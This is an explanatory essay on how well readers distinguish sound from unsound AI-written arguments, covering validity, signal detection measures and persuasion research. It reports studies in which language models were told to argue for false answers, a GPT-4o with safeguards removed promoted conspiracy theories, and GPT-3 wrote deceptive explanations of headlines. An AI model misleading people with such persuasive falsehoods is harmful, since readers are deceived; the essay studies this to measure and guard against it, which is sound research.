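# Whether readers can tell sound from unsound AI-written arguments

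## What does it mean to tell a sound argument from an unsound one?

Language models can write arguments for both true and false conclusions, and people now read a great many of them. A language model is a computer program trained on an enormous amount of text to continue a piece of writing one fragment at a time, then trained further to do what users ask. Its training text includes arguments for nearly every position anyone has defended, so it can argue for whichever conclusion the user names, and then for the opposite one. This is less of a problem if readers accept the good arguments and reject the bad ones.

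Two short arguments show where the difficulty lies. They have the same conclusion:

- All ducks are birds. No birds are mammals. Therefore, no ducks are mammals.
- Some ducks are birds. No birds are mammals. Therefore, no ducks are mammals.

Every sentence in both arguments is true, but only the first argument is good. Sanson, in *Philosophy 112*, uses the "some ducks" version as an example of bad reasoning from true information. If only some ducks were birds, the argument would not rule out that the rest were mammals. A reader going at an ordinary pace may well accept both arguments, since the conclusion is obviously right and the texts differ by one word. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman reports in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that a large majority of college students endorse a similar argument: roses are flowers, some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly. This doesn't follow,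 because the flowers that fade quickly might not include any roses.

### Validity, soundness and fallacy

An argument is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are true. It is sound when it is valid and its premises are actually true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the example of an argument that all toasters are made of gold, that everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and that all toasters are therefore time-travel devices. This argument is valid, but it is unsound because its premises are false.

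Validity is usually a matter of form, so one way to expose a flaw in an argument is to keep its form and change its subject. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy does this with the argument that every pope lives in the Vatican, John Paul II lives in the Vatican, and therefore John Paul II is a pope. That argument looked fine while he was pope, but nobody is fooled by the argument of the same form that every basketball is round, the Earth is round, and therefore the Earth is a basketball. The argument about the pope was unsound even though its conclusion was true, and finding its flaw would have been no reason to think he wasn't pope.

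Most arguments about medicine, politics or ethics do not try to guarantee their conclusions, so the definition must be broadened to cover them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* describes a murder case in which a witness saw the accused pull the trigger, the bullet came from his gun, and he had written an e-mail threatening the victim. Together these facts make guilt likely, though none of them proves it. Many informal logicians require the premises of such an argument to be acceptable, relevant to the conclusion, and sufficient to warrant it. Similarly, a non-deductive argument is sound when its premises are true and support the conclusion as strongly as claimed. The evidence against the accused may therefore be enough to support "he probably did it" without coming close to supporting "he certainly did it".

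Extending the definition of soundness to non-deductive arguments creates two problems. A sound non-deductive argument can have a false conclusion, which a sound deductive argument cannot. For example, the evidence may strongly support a guilty verdict even though someone framed the accused. Careful people also disagree about how much support is enough. Moral arguments are harder still to classify, because philosophers dispute whether moral premises can be true or false, and in practice people judge them by whether they are reasonable. Any experiment on the subject therefore depends on someone first deciding which arguments count as unsound, and that decision is harder to defend for moral arguments, such as those about abortion, than for simple factual ones.

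A fallacy is a recognised pattern of reasoning that seems to support a conclusion but does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a working definition of a fallacy as an argument that "seems to be better than it really is". Some fallacies are faults of logical form, like the argument about the pope. Others depend on wording or content. For instance, someone might argue that the end of life is death, that the end of life is also happiness, and that death is therefore happiness. "End" means finish in the first premise and purpose in the second.

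"Unsound" and "fallacious" don't pick out the same arguments. The toaster argument is unsound because its premises are false, but it commits no fallacy. An argument can also be fallacious but sound, as can happen with begging the question, where a premise restates the conclusion in other words. The standard example, from the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately, is that unlimited freedom of speech benefits the state because it is in the community's interest that everyone be free to express their sentiments without limit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on fallacies points out that this kind of reasoning is valid. If the premise is also true, the argument meets the definition of soundness, yet it gives a doubter no reason to change their mind. An experimenter who wants a clean set of sound arguments should therefore leave out circular ones.

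### True conclusions, convincing arguments and changed minds

An experimenter can ask four separate questions: whether an argument's conclusion is true, whether the argument is sound, whether the reader finds it convincing, and whether the reader's belief changes. Researchers often test one of these and draw conclusions about another.

The answers to the four questions can easily differ for the same argument. The "some ducks" argument has a true conclusion but is unsound. The argument about roses is unsound but convinces most students, while a long mathematical proof may be sound but fail to convince readers who cannot follow it. A reader may also find an argument convincing without changing their beliefs, because they already accepted its conclusion, as nearly everyone already accepts that ducks are not mammals. And a reader may change their mind without weighing the argument, because they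 assume that a machine that writes so well must know its subject. Persuasion is the change in a reader's belief after an argument, whether or not the argument is sound, so measuring it answers only the last of the four questions.

An experiment that uses true conclusions as a stand-in for sound arguments can end up measuring what participants already know instead of how well they follow reasoning. If every sound argument supports a true conclusion and every unsound one supports a false conclusion, a participant who knows the facts can sort the arguments perfectly without reading the premises. Pairs like the two duck arguments avoid this problem, because knowing whether their conclusions are true does not help anyone tell them apart.

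### Measuring discrimination

Discrimination is how much more readily a reader accepts sound arguments than unsound ones, so measuring it requires acceptance rates for both. Suppose researchers find that people accept 70% of a set of unsound AI-written arguments. If the same people also accept 70% of sound arguments, they cannot tell the difference. If they accept 99% of the sound ones, they are lenient but still discriminate considerably.

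A study of whether readers can tell sound arguments from unsound ones has to include both kinds. *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* (Guay, Berinsky and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about research on false news. Many studies have asked people to rate only false items. That design cannot separate people who are especially prone to believing falsehoods from people who believe most news, true or false. A warning label would also appear to work if it made everyone distrust all news equally. Guay and colleagues recommend showing a mix of true and false items, using the difference between their ratings as the main result, and then looking at each kind separately to see where the difference comes from.

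By showing a reader both sound and unsound arguments, a researcher can measure the reader's hit rate, which is the share of sound arguments the reader accepts, and false-alarm rate, which is the share of unsound ones the reader accepts. These terms come from signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, such as whether a listener could tell a faint tone from silence.

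*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes a model that can be applied to readers judging arguments. Each argument seems good to the reader to some degree, and the reader accepts those above a threshold. Sound arguments seem better on average, but both kinds vary, and they overlap. Lowering the threshold therefore raises both the hit rate (the share of sound arguments accepted) and the false alarm rate (the share of unsound arguments accepted). A reader can raise the hit rate while cutting false alarms only by getting better at telling the two kinds apart, which reduces the overlap.

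A reader's response bias is the position of their threshold, which reflects their general readiness to accept arguments, whether sound or unsound. Stanislaw and Todorov cite analyses of this kind showing that instructions about reasonable doubt change how willing jurors are to convict, but not how well they tell the guilty from the innocent. A reader's threshold can also differ from one claim to another. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) treats a person's overall threshold and their extra readiness to accept congenial claims as separate factors.

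The usual measure of discrimination is called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The z function converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. The z of 80% is how far the point with 80% of the curve's area to its left is from the middle, in standard deviations. z is 0 for 50%, positive for higher percentages and negative for lower ones. The resulting d′ is the distance, in standard deviations, between how good sound arguments seem on average and how good unsound ones seem. A d′ of 0 means that the reader cannot tell them apart.

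Now take two imaginary readers. Reader A accepts 80% of sound arguments and 70% of unsound ones. Reader B accepts 50% and 10%.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 70% | 10% |
| z(hit rate) | 0.84 | 0 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | 0.52 | −1.28 |
| d′ | 0.32 | 1.28 |

Arguments persuade A far more often than B, and A discriminates far worse. Notice what a one-sided study would make of them. A researcher who used only sound arguments would conclude that A is the better judge, since A accepts 80% of them and B only half. B really does pay a price for caution, missing every second good argument. Even so, if half the arguments are sound, B judges 70% of them correctly and A 55%. (How much an acceptance from either reader is worth in practice depends also on how common sound arguments are.)

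In *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, Batailler, Brannon and colleagues measure response bias with an index, c, calculated by averaging the two z scores and reversing the sign. A negative c indicates a lean towards accepting. Reader A has a c of −0.68 and Reader B has a c of 0.64, so they differ about as much in their readiness to accept arguments as in discernment.

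Many researchers subtract the percentage of unsound arguments a reader accepts from the percentage of sound ones. This ranks A and B in the same order as d′ does (10 points against 40), but Stanislaw and Todorov warn that subtraction mixes discrimination with response bias. A reader who accepts 50% of sound and 40% of unsound arguments has a gap of 10 points and a d′ of 0.25. A reader who accepts 99% and 89% has the same gap but a d′ of 1.10. In the bell-curve model, the second reader has a very low threshold for accepting arguments but distinguishes sound from unsound ones much better.

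That conclusion depends on how readers' impressions are distributed. The d′ measure is free of response bias only if impressions of sound arguments and of unsound ones both follow bell curves with the same spread. Yes-or-no answers can't show whether they do, but ratings can. If readers rate each argument on a scale, a researcher can compute a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off, plot one against the other, and measure the area under the curve. This area is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen sound argument above a randomly chosen unsound one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. If the impressions do follow bell curves with the same spread, Reader A would score about 0.59 and Reader B about 0.82.

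The choice of measure can reverse a finding. *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* are online games that teach players the tricks of misinformation, and early studies reported that players became better at resisting fake news. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five of those studies using the area under the curve. Where the true and fake items were comparable, players had become more inclined to call everything false but no better at telling the two apart. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, pooled 33 experiments on games and videos, with 37,025 participants, and found that discrimination did improve. Their conclusion, quoted in Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation*, was that it improved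 without any general rise in distrust. The larger analysis deserves more weight, but both required ratings of true news as well as fake, because ratings of fake news alone cannot show whether people have become better at telling the two apart or only more distrustful.

### How studies present the arguments

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 122 people read explanations that three language models, now several generations old, had written for their own answers to exam and trivia questions. Each participant saw 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The participants' average area under the curve was between 0.59 and 0.60 for all three models, about the same as the imaginary Reader A's. The models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see, separated right answers from wrong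 ones considerably better, at 0.75 to 0.78. However, the study measured whether people could tell correct answers from incorrect ones, not sound explanations from unsound ones. A model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and a reader who noticed this and gave the answer a low probability would have scored worse as a result.

Steyvers and colleagues used a fixed text, which participants could not question. In a live conversation, the participant writes back and the model adapts its case to their replies. In consultancy, one AI argues to a judge for an assigned answer that is wrong about half the time, so a judge who believes everything will be right about half the time. In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers, and the judge cannot accept both. Debate therefore resembles what psychologists call a forced-choice task, where a general readiness to accept arguments neither helps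 nor hinders the judge, who has to compare the two cases with each other rather than hold each to a threshold for acceptance.

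## How do researchers establish which arguments are unsound?

Researchers must label each argument sound or unsound before they can calculate readers' hit rates and false-alarm rates. If some of those labels are wrong, good judges will look worse than they are. Suppose a reader accepts 80% of sound arguments and 20% of unsound ones, which gives a d′ of 1.68. If a fifth of the arguments with each label are mislabeled, the same reader will appear to accept 68% of sound arguments and 32% of unsound ones, and d′ will drop to 0.94.

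Researchers label arguments as sound or unsound using several methods, from looking up the right answer to asking experts. None of these methods gives certain labels for the kind of argument people usually read.

### Questions with known answers

The simplest method is to take questions with known answers and tell a model to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) did this with a two-option quiz in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. For factual questions, they gave the model the correct answer and privately told it to steer its human partner towards or away from it. The prompt described the task as a role-play in which lying was fine. One quiz item correctly stated that Darwin made his scientific voyage on the Beagle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model instructed to argue that this was false, swapped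 two ships, writing that Darwin's was the Endeavour and Captain Cook's was the Beagle.

Labeling arguments by whether their answers are correct takes little work, because nobody has to read the arguments. But the label then describes the answer and not the reasoning, a problem the study by Steyvers and colleagues also had. A model can even defend a false answer with valid reasoning if it starts from a false premise.

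Two arguments for the same wrong answer can be unsound in different ways. Another item in the same quiz stated that Luther was the first name of the man who began the Reformation in Germany. Claude argued that this was true, claiming that Martin was a middle name and that early monastery documents called him Luther Martin. Those claims would support the answer if they were true. DeepSeek v3, given the same task, wrote that everyone knows Martin Luther nailed his theses to the church door, which doesn't show that Luther was a first name and, if anything, suggests the opposite. A reader needs some knowledge of history to catch Claude's error, but only needs to pay attention to catch DeepSeek's. A study that labels both as "arguments for the wrong answer" mixes these two abilities together.

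Arguments for true conclusions can also contain false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed argue for or against conspiracy theories, about nine in ten of which were false. They then used an AI system with web access to rate the model's factual claims. It rated 26.5% of the claims made in favour of the theories as false, and 11.8% of the claims made against them. Most of the claims supporting the theories were therefore accurate. Costello and colleagues distinguish the "local" truth of each claim from the "global" truth of the conclusion. A model can choose true facts, leave out their context and arrange them to suggest something false, and checking each claim separately would not reveal the problem.

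Researchers have to label whether an argument's conclusion is true separately from whether it follows from the premises. For *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, an early language model, explain why each of a set of headlines was true and also why it was false. Each researcher then independently broke the explanations into premises and conclusions and judged whether the conclusions followed. They discarded explanations until there were roughly as many valid as invalid ones in both the honest and the deceptive groups. For example, one false headline said that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive-health organisation, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation was that it had announced a bus tour for a campaign with another name. This is invalid because the headline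 would not follow even if the tour were real. By labelling validity separately, the researchers could show that participants believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid.

Even the answer key can be wrong. Danry and colleagues print an example in which "The black box in a plane is black" counts as true, and the explanation that black boxes are bright orange counts as deceptive. Black boxes are in fact orange. Liu and colleagues had a different problem with their forecasting questions, such as whether Tesla's share price would rise, because these had no correct answer yet. They treated the answer that fitted the recent trend as the correct one. (Their main results held up when they left these questions out.)

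### Planted flaws

A researcher can also start from a good argument and damage it. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) did this to 133 papers from AI conferences to test AI systems that write peer reviews. They first had a language model map which results supported which conclusions, and which conclusions supported the main findings. The model then broke one of those links and edited the text to match. Some edits presented a correlation as a cause. Others added a result that the experiments had not produced, so that a paper reporting a 5% gain in accuracy went on to report a larger gain of 7%. Others changed a number in a table, such as 0.907 to 0.807, so that the paper's conclusion no longer fitted its data.

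Dycke and Gurevych also made harmless edits to each paper, such as switching between American and British spelling or moving tables to the end, as a control in case reviewers responded to any change at all. When only the spelling, wording or layout changed, the overlap between the points in the AI reviewers' old and new reviews was between 0.27 and 0.57, where 1 means identical. The planted flaws had no significantly greater effect than the harmless edits. Without the control, a researcher might have taken the changes in the reviews as a sign that the systems had detected the flaws. The reviewers were built on AI models from 2025 and earlier, so the result doesn't show how people would respond, but the technique would work just as well with human readers.

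The weak point is the assumption that the original paper was sound and that the edit made it unsound. Dycke and Gurevych used papers that had passed peer review, which makes soundness more likely but proves little about any single paper. They also asked three researchers to check 92 of the flawed versions, and the researchers judged that 90.2% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness. However, most of the edits had only one judge. On the 25 used to measure agreement, the score was 0.20, where 0 is the level expected from random answers and 1 is perfect agreement. For a yes-or-no question, 0.20 means that two judges agree about 60% of the time. Some edits were also ambiguous. For instance, adding "significant" to a finding makes a false statistical claim if the reader takes the word in its technical sense, but otherwise only adds emphasis.

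Flaws that researchers plant in arguments may differ from the errors that language models make unprompted, so a study that uses planted flaws may not show how well readers catch the models' own errors.

### Collections of labelled fallacies

Computer scientists have built large collections of fallacious and non-fallacious texts, mainly to train software that detects fallacies, and psychologists can use them too. *CoCoLoFa* (Yeh, Wan and Huang, 2024) contains 7,706 comments on 648 news articles, written by 143 paid online workers. For each comment, the researchers gave a worker an article and asked for either one of eight fallacies or a comment without any. GPT-4 offered suggestions, and the worker typed the final version. A worker asked for a slippery slope, which claims that one step will lead to something much worse, might write that legalising abortion makes killing seem normal. Each comment's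 label therefore records what the researchers asked for, which may differ from what the worker wrote.

To check the labels, Yeh and colleagues had two experts with doctorates in linguistics go through 237 of the comments. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

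The experts' average kappa was 0.47, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed fairly well on appeals to worse problems, which dismiss a complaint because other things are worse (0.74), but poorly on hasty generalisations (0.21). Their kappa was only 0.28 on whether a comment was free of fallacies. This is a problem for measuring whether readers can tell sound from unsound arguments, because the fallacy-free comments have to serve as the sound ones.

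One comment that divided the experts said the majority's voice should guide lawmakers because that is what democracy is about. One expert labelled this a fallacy, while the other thought it was a reasonable point about what "democracy" means. Neither expert was clearly mistaken.

Helwe, Calamai and colleagues (2023) accept in *MAFALDA* that such disagreements can be legitimate. They relabelled 200 texts from earlier collections, discussing each fallacious passage together and allowing it more than one correct label. For example, someone who argues that a candidate will win the next primary because he won the last one may be inferring a cause where there is none or exaggerating a real advantage. Even with this leniency, four other people who labelled 20 of the texts often failed to match the official labels. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed fallacies and false alarms, they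 averaged 0.75 for whether a passage was fallacious and 0.19 for which fallacy it contained. A researcher who uses these texts would do better to ask readers whether a passage is fallacious than which fallacy it contains.

The texts with no fallacy label also pose problems. Of the 200 texts, 71 were originally labeled as containing no fallacy, but Helwe and colleagues found fallacies in some of them. The original annotators had checked each text for only one type of fallacy. A comment can also be unsound without containing a fallacy, like the argument about golden toasters. And *MAFALDA* counts any argument whose premises do not guarantee the conclusion as a fallacy, which includes even the strong case against the accused murderer.

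Careful study design can prevent an article's subject from revealing whether a comment is fallacious. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) used comments from CoCoLoFa to study how a supposed author affects people's ratings. It paired each article with a fallacious comment for some participants and a non-fallacious one for others.

### Syllogisms and absurd reasons

Researchers don't need annotators for formal syllogisms, because they can prove which ones are valid. The valid argument about ducks has the form "All A are B; no B are C; therefore, no A are C." If something were both A and C, it would also be B, but by the second premise nothing is both B and C. Researchers can fill such forms with any subject, so they can write valid arguments for unbelievable conclusions and invalid arguments for believable ones.

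Few real arguments look like this, though. To apply the method to a chatbot's three-paragraph case for a wealth tax, a researcher would first have to rewrite it as a syllogism and supply its unstated premises, and its validity would depend on which premises the researcher chose. The instructions to participants also matter, because someone who rejects the toaster argument may have missed that it is valid or may have correctly judged it unsound.

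Researchers can also avoid disputes over labels by writing reasons so bad that nobody would defend them, such as "Voting should be compulsory, because many polling stations are in schools." Experimenters have compared such reasons with good ones on moral and philosophical questions. If readers found both equally convincing, this would be strong evidence that they were not weighing the reasons at all.

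Passing the test proves much less. A reader can reject the polling-station argument just by noticing that the reason is irrelevant to the conclusion. Checking for relevance doesn't help when all the reasons are relevant but a study is misreported or a word changes meaning halfway through. Absurd reasons seem so much worse than good ones that even a careless reader will have a high d′, but the same reader might have a d′ near zero for the subtler errors that a language model is likely to make.

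### Expert verdicts

Where there is no proof or answer key, researchers can ask experts. Several of the other methods also rely partly on expert judgment. For example, linguists checked the labels in CoCoLoFa, and Danry and colleagues decided for themselves which explanations were valid.

It matters whether experts judge an argument's reasoning or its verdict. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) argue that tests of moral competence should score the reasoning. They compare this to mathematics, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would also reproduce their mistakes. In their first experiment, 590 members of the public compared pairs of answers to moral dilemmas and said which was better at particular parts of the task, such as identifying what was morally relevant or explaining why it mattered.

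On average, 72% of the raters sided with the majority. Each comparison had about twelve raters, so the majority side would have averaged a little over 60% even if they had all chosen at random. Using such ratings to test whether the public can judge arguments is also circular, because it checks the public's judgments against the public's own judgments. Experts could provide an independent standard, but only if they agree.

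### When the experts disagree

Experts in ethics and philosophy often disagree. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. Among the main theories of ethics, 32% accepted or leaned towards deontology (which centres on duties), 31% towards consequentialism (which judges acts by their outcomes) and 37% towards virtue ethics (which centres on character). On whether there are objective moral facts, 62% leaned towards yes and 26% towards no. On whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise kill five people, 56% were against and 22% were in favour.

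Researchers have no agreed answer to check a premise against when it is a moral claim such as "It is always wrong to kill one person to save five." Other faults are easier to establish. Philosophers who disagree about assisted dying can still agree that an argument for it is invalid, or that it uses "dignity" in two senses. They can also agree that there is an error if the argument puts public support at 80% when the survey it cites found 40%.

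Researchers could score only the inference and ignore whether the premises are true, but validity is very easy to achieve. The argument "If grass is green, eating meat is wrong; grass is green; therefore, eating meat is wrong" is valid, and it remains valid if "wrong" is replaced with "permissible". Neither version should persuade anyone. A writer can make any invalid argument valid by adding the premise that if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion. This moves the fault from the inference to a premise, which this method doesn't check.

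A researcher could instead use only premises that all sides accept, such as that pain is usually bad for the person who feels it. But such mild premises seldom lead to a disputed conclusion on their own. When someone shows that they do, people who dislike the conclusion often stop accepting the premises. The few arguments left would not much resemble the ones people have about abortion or immigration. Universal agreement also doesn't guarantee truth, as the history of moral opinion shows.

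The most promising option is probably to look for agreement among experts who reject each other's conclusions. If a philosopher who thinks abortion is wrong and one who thinks it is permissible both say that an argument against abortion equivocates, the verdict is unlikely to come from their views on abortion, since one of them shares the argument's conclusion and has reason to judge it favorably. In CoCoLoFa, however, experts often disagreed about whether a short news comment contained a fallacy, and philosophers judging longer arguments on subjects they care about may agree no more often. A researcher who kept only the unanimous cases would throw away many arguments, and the remaining flaws would tend to be obvious. Philosophers with similar training may also overlook the same mistakes.

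Planting a flaw gets around part of this problem, because the researcher needs to know only that one version of an argument is worse than another. Here is an invented moral argument in three versions:

- Original: It is wrong to exploit people. Unpaid internships exploit people, because they take unfair advantage of those who need experience. Therefore, unpaid internships are wrong.
- Equivocation: It is wrong to exploit people. Unpaid internships exploit people, because they make productive use of those who need experience. Therefore, unpaid internships are wrong.
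- Neutral edit: It is wrong to exploit people. Unpaid internships exploit people, because they take unfair advantage of people seeking experience. Therefore, unpaid internships are wrong.

In the second version, "exploit" means treating people unfairly in the first sentence and merely making use of them in the next. By the same reasoning, every paid job would be wrong, since employers make use of their staff too. The third version changes about as many words as the second but keeps the reasoning intact. All three have the same conclusion, so if the researcher assigns readers to versions at random, their existing opinions of internships should affect their judgments of each version about equally.

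Suppose that 60% of readers accept the original, 57% accept the neutral edit and 45% accept the equivocating version. Of the 15-point drop from the original to the equivocating version, rewording accounts for 3 points and the flaw for the other 12. The researcher can work this out without deciding whether unpaid internships are unfair. A reader who thinks that interns get a good deal will deny that internships take unfair advantage of anyone, and may reasonably reject all three versions. The researcher can therefore say that the equivocating version deserves less acceptance than the other two, but has no grounds for counting that reader's rejection of the original as a mistake.

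## What do theories of persuasion predict about strong and weak arguments?

Psychologists had studied how people respond to good and bad arguments for decades before language models could write them. Their theories differ on when people examine an argument closely and what makes an argument strong, so they give different reasons to expect that readers will or won't recognize a bad argument written by an AI.

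### Two routes to persuasion

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model around 1980. "Elaboration" is their word for thinking about an issue and the reasons given. Readers who are motivated and able to think hard about an issue take the "central route". They examine the arguments and are persuaded if their own thoughts in response are mostly favourable. Readers who lack the motivation or the ability take the "peripheral route" and rely on cues, such as the writer's expertise, other people's opinions, or the number of arguments.

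O'Keefe, in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, describes the routes as two ends of a scale, with mixtures in between. He also argues that the peripheral route is often rational, because people can't scrutinise everything. It wouldn't be sensible to think as hard about choosing a chocolate bar as about choosing a career.

*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) tested the model on 145 students at the University of Missouri. Each heard a recording arguing that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject to graduate. Half learned that the university might make such changes the following year, and half that any change was ten years off. Some believed that the recording was based on a report by a local high school class, and others that the report came from a national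 commission under a Princeton professor.

The researchers also varied the strength of the arguments. The strong version relied on data, such as evidence that exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. The weak version relied more on opinions and anecdotes, such as one about a friend of the author's who had taken a similar exam and now had a prestigious academic job. Both versions contained eight arguments and were the same length. The table shows the students' average support for the exam afterwards, in standard deviations above or below the overall mean.

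| | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, Princeton professor | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong arguments, high-school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak arguments, Princeton professor | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak arguments, high-school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |

Eighteen students who heard no recording averaged −0.18. Among students who might have to sit the exam, strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones by about 1.1 standard deviations, while the source made a difference of only 0.1. Among those with nothing at stake, argument strength made a difference of 0.3 and the source 0.7. This second group remembered as many of the arguments as the first, so they had evidently been listening.

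Later studies mostly support the model. According to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, a 2015 meta-analysis by Carpenter pooled 134 effects and found that strong arguments had a bigger advantage over weak ones when people processed the message carefully. The advantage was smaller in studies that measured attitudes both before and after the message. Across all conditions, the average correlation between argument strength and persuasion was modest, at below 0.3.

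### What made the strong arguments strong?

Petty and colleagues chose their arguments by first testing a pool of them on students. They classed arguments that prompted mostly favourable thoughts as strong and those that prompted mostly objections as weak. "Strong" therefore meant something like "convincing to students who think about it", so it is unsurprising that strong arguments convinced students who thought about them. O'Keefe, quoted in *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002), compares this to discovering that bachelors are unmarried. He points out that if the careful students had not preferred the strong arguments, the researchers could have blamed their choice of arguments and kept the theory.

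The objection doesn't invalidate the whole experiment. The gap between strong and weak arguments shrank when students had nothing at stake, and no pretest could have guaranteed that. But this finding is about attention, and it leaves open whether attentive people accept sound arguments more readily than unsound ones.

Defenders can reply that the strong arguments really were better, and O'Keefe himself thinks this is apparent from reading them. In the 2002 study, two judges checked this by going through 18 of Petty and Cacioppo's arguments with a list of critical questions, such as whether anything else could explain a rise in grades. The answers were 90% favourable and 3% unfavourable for the strong arguments, compared with 71% favourable and 25% unfavourable for the weak ones.

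Still, some of the weak arguments took little reasoning to recognize as weak. One was that the exam would increase students' anxiety, which most students would count against it. *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* (2020) reports that some "weak" arguments in other persuasion studies also cited consequences that participants would not care about or would actively dislike. Someone may reject an argument like that because the consequence is bad, without considering whether the evidence supports the claim.

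Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, distinguish whether a policy would really have the claimed effect from whether that effect would be good. When they asked people to rate Petty and Cacioppo's strong and weak arguments, the ratings differed only on whether the effect would be good.

The 2002 study then tested the first question by itself. Sixty students at the University of Nijmegen read that a new oral exam would raise grades, improve teaching and lead to higher starting salaries. Half of them got worse evidence for these benefits. Their text said that grades had risen by 34% at a university with the exam, but that the university had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials over the same period. For the claim about better teaching, it cited a teacher instead of the education ministry.

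The flawed text was about as persuasive as the version without planted flaws, even among students who thought the exam was coming to their own university the next year. With only 15 students per version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in attitudes. The thoughts students listed after reading are more informative. Only 2 of the 302 mentioned a flaw, which is very few even though half of the students had no planted flaws to notice. In *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken later varied both the desirability of the consequences and the quality of the evidence for them. More desirable consequences made a text more persuasive, but better evidence again did not.

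People seem to judge arguments better when they see one claim at a time. Hoeken, Timmers and Schellens (2012), in *Arguing about desirable consequences*, asked 235 people with no training in argumentation to rate 30 claims, each with a supporting argument from analogy, authority or consequences. The researchers had weakened arguments by breaking established rules for each type, and participants responded to most, but not all, of these violations. Because the rules didn't depend on anyone's reactions, the circularity objection doesn't apply to this result. The study may still overstate how well ordinary readers judge arguments, because a single claim with a rating scale under it prompts people to look for faults more than a page of continuous prose does.

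### Lazy with their own arguments, careful with other people's

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber propose that reasoning evolved mainly to persuade others and to evaluate their arguments. On this argumentative theory, a speaker can offer the first reason that comes to mind, because a listener who isn't satisfied will object and the speaker can then find a better one. The listener has more to lose, because they will be misled if they accept bad reasons and learn nothing if they reject every reason. Mercier and Sperber therefore expect people to be lazy about their own arguments and much more discerning about other people's, which is also why they expect groups to reason well.

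Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* by having people unknowingly judge their own arguments. Participants answered simple logic problems and gave a reason for each answer. In one problem, a shop sells apples among other things, and none of the apples are organic. It follows that some of the shop's fruit isn't organic, but people are tempted to conclude that none of it is. Participants then evaluated answers and reasons presented as other people's, though one answer and its reason were their own. Across two experiments, 56% and 58% of those who didn't realise this rejected the argument they had given a few minutes earlier.

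Those percentages alone could reflect a general distrust of other people, which would be only a change in response bias. However, participants rejected their own arguments more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right, so thinking that an argument was someone else's made them better at telling good from bad.

Discover Magazine's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* notes that about half of the participants noticed the trick, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. They had tended to do well on the logic problems. Some of the remaining half may have paid little attention the first time, in which case part of the improvement came from reading the problem properly.

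Mercier and Sperber (2019) predict that, for a given amount of effort, readers should reach the same verdict on an argument whoever wrote it, though they may put less effort into one from someone they distrust. A competent mathematician, for example, finds a proof equally convincing whether or not they trust its author. In an experiment they cite, people read equally strong arguments from highly trusted and highly distrusted sources, and the source did not seem to affect their evaluations.

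### How far should an argument move a reader?

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn, Mike Oaksford and Adam Corner start from what a reader ought to do. On their Bayesian account, an argument is strong if a reader would be much more likely to encounter it were the conclusion true than were it false. The odds form of Bayes' rule then gives the amount by which belief should change:

odds after the argument = odds before × P(argument | conclusion true) / P(argument | conclusion false)

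The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 25% chance that a new drug works better than the old one, which is odds of 1 to 3, and then reads that a trial favoured the new drug. A trial like this would favour the new drug 80% of the time if it is better and 10% of the time if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 8, so the odds become 8 to 3, or 73%.

This assumes that the writer reported the trial honestly. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the writer would claim a favourable trial whatever the facts. The probability of reading the claim is then 90% if the drug is better (half of 80% plus half of 100%) and 55% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio drops to 1.6, and the reader's belief that the drug is better should rise only from 25% to 35%. If the writer would certainly make the claim either way, the ratio is 1 and the reader should stay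 at 25%.

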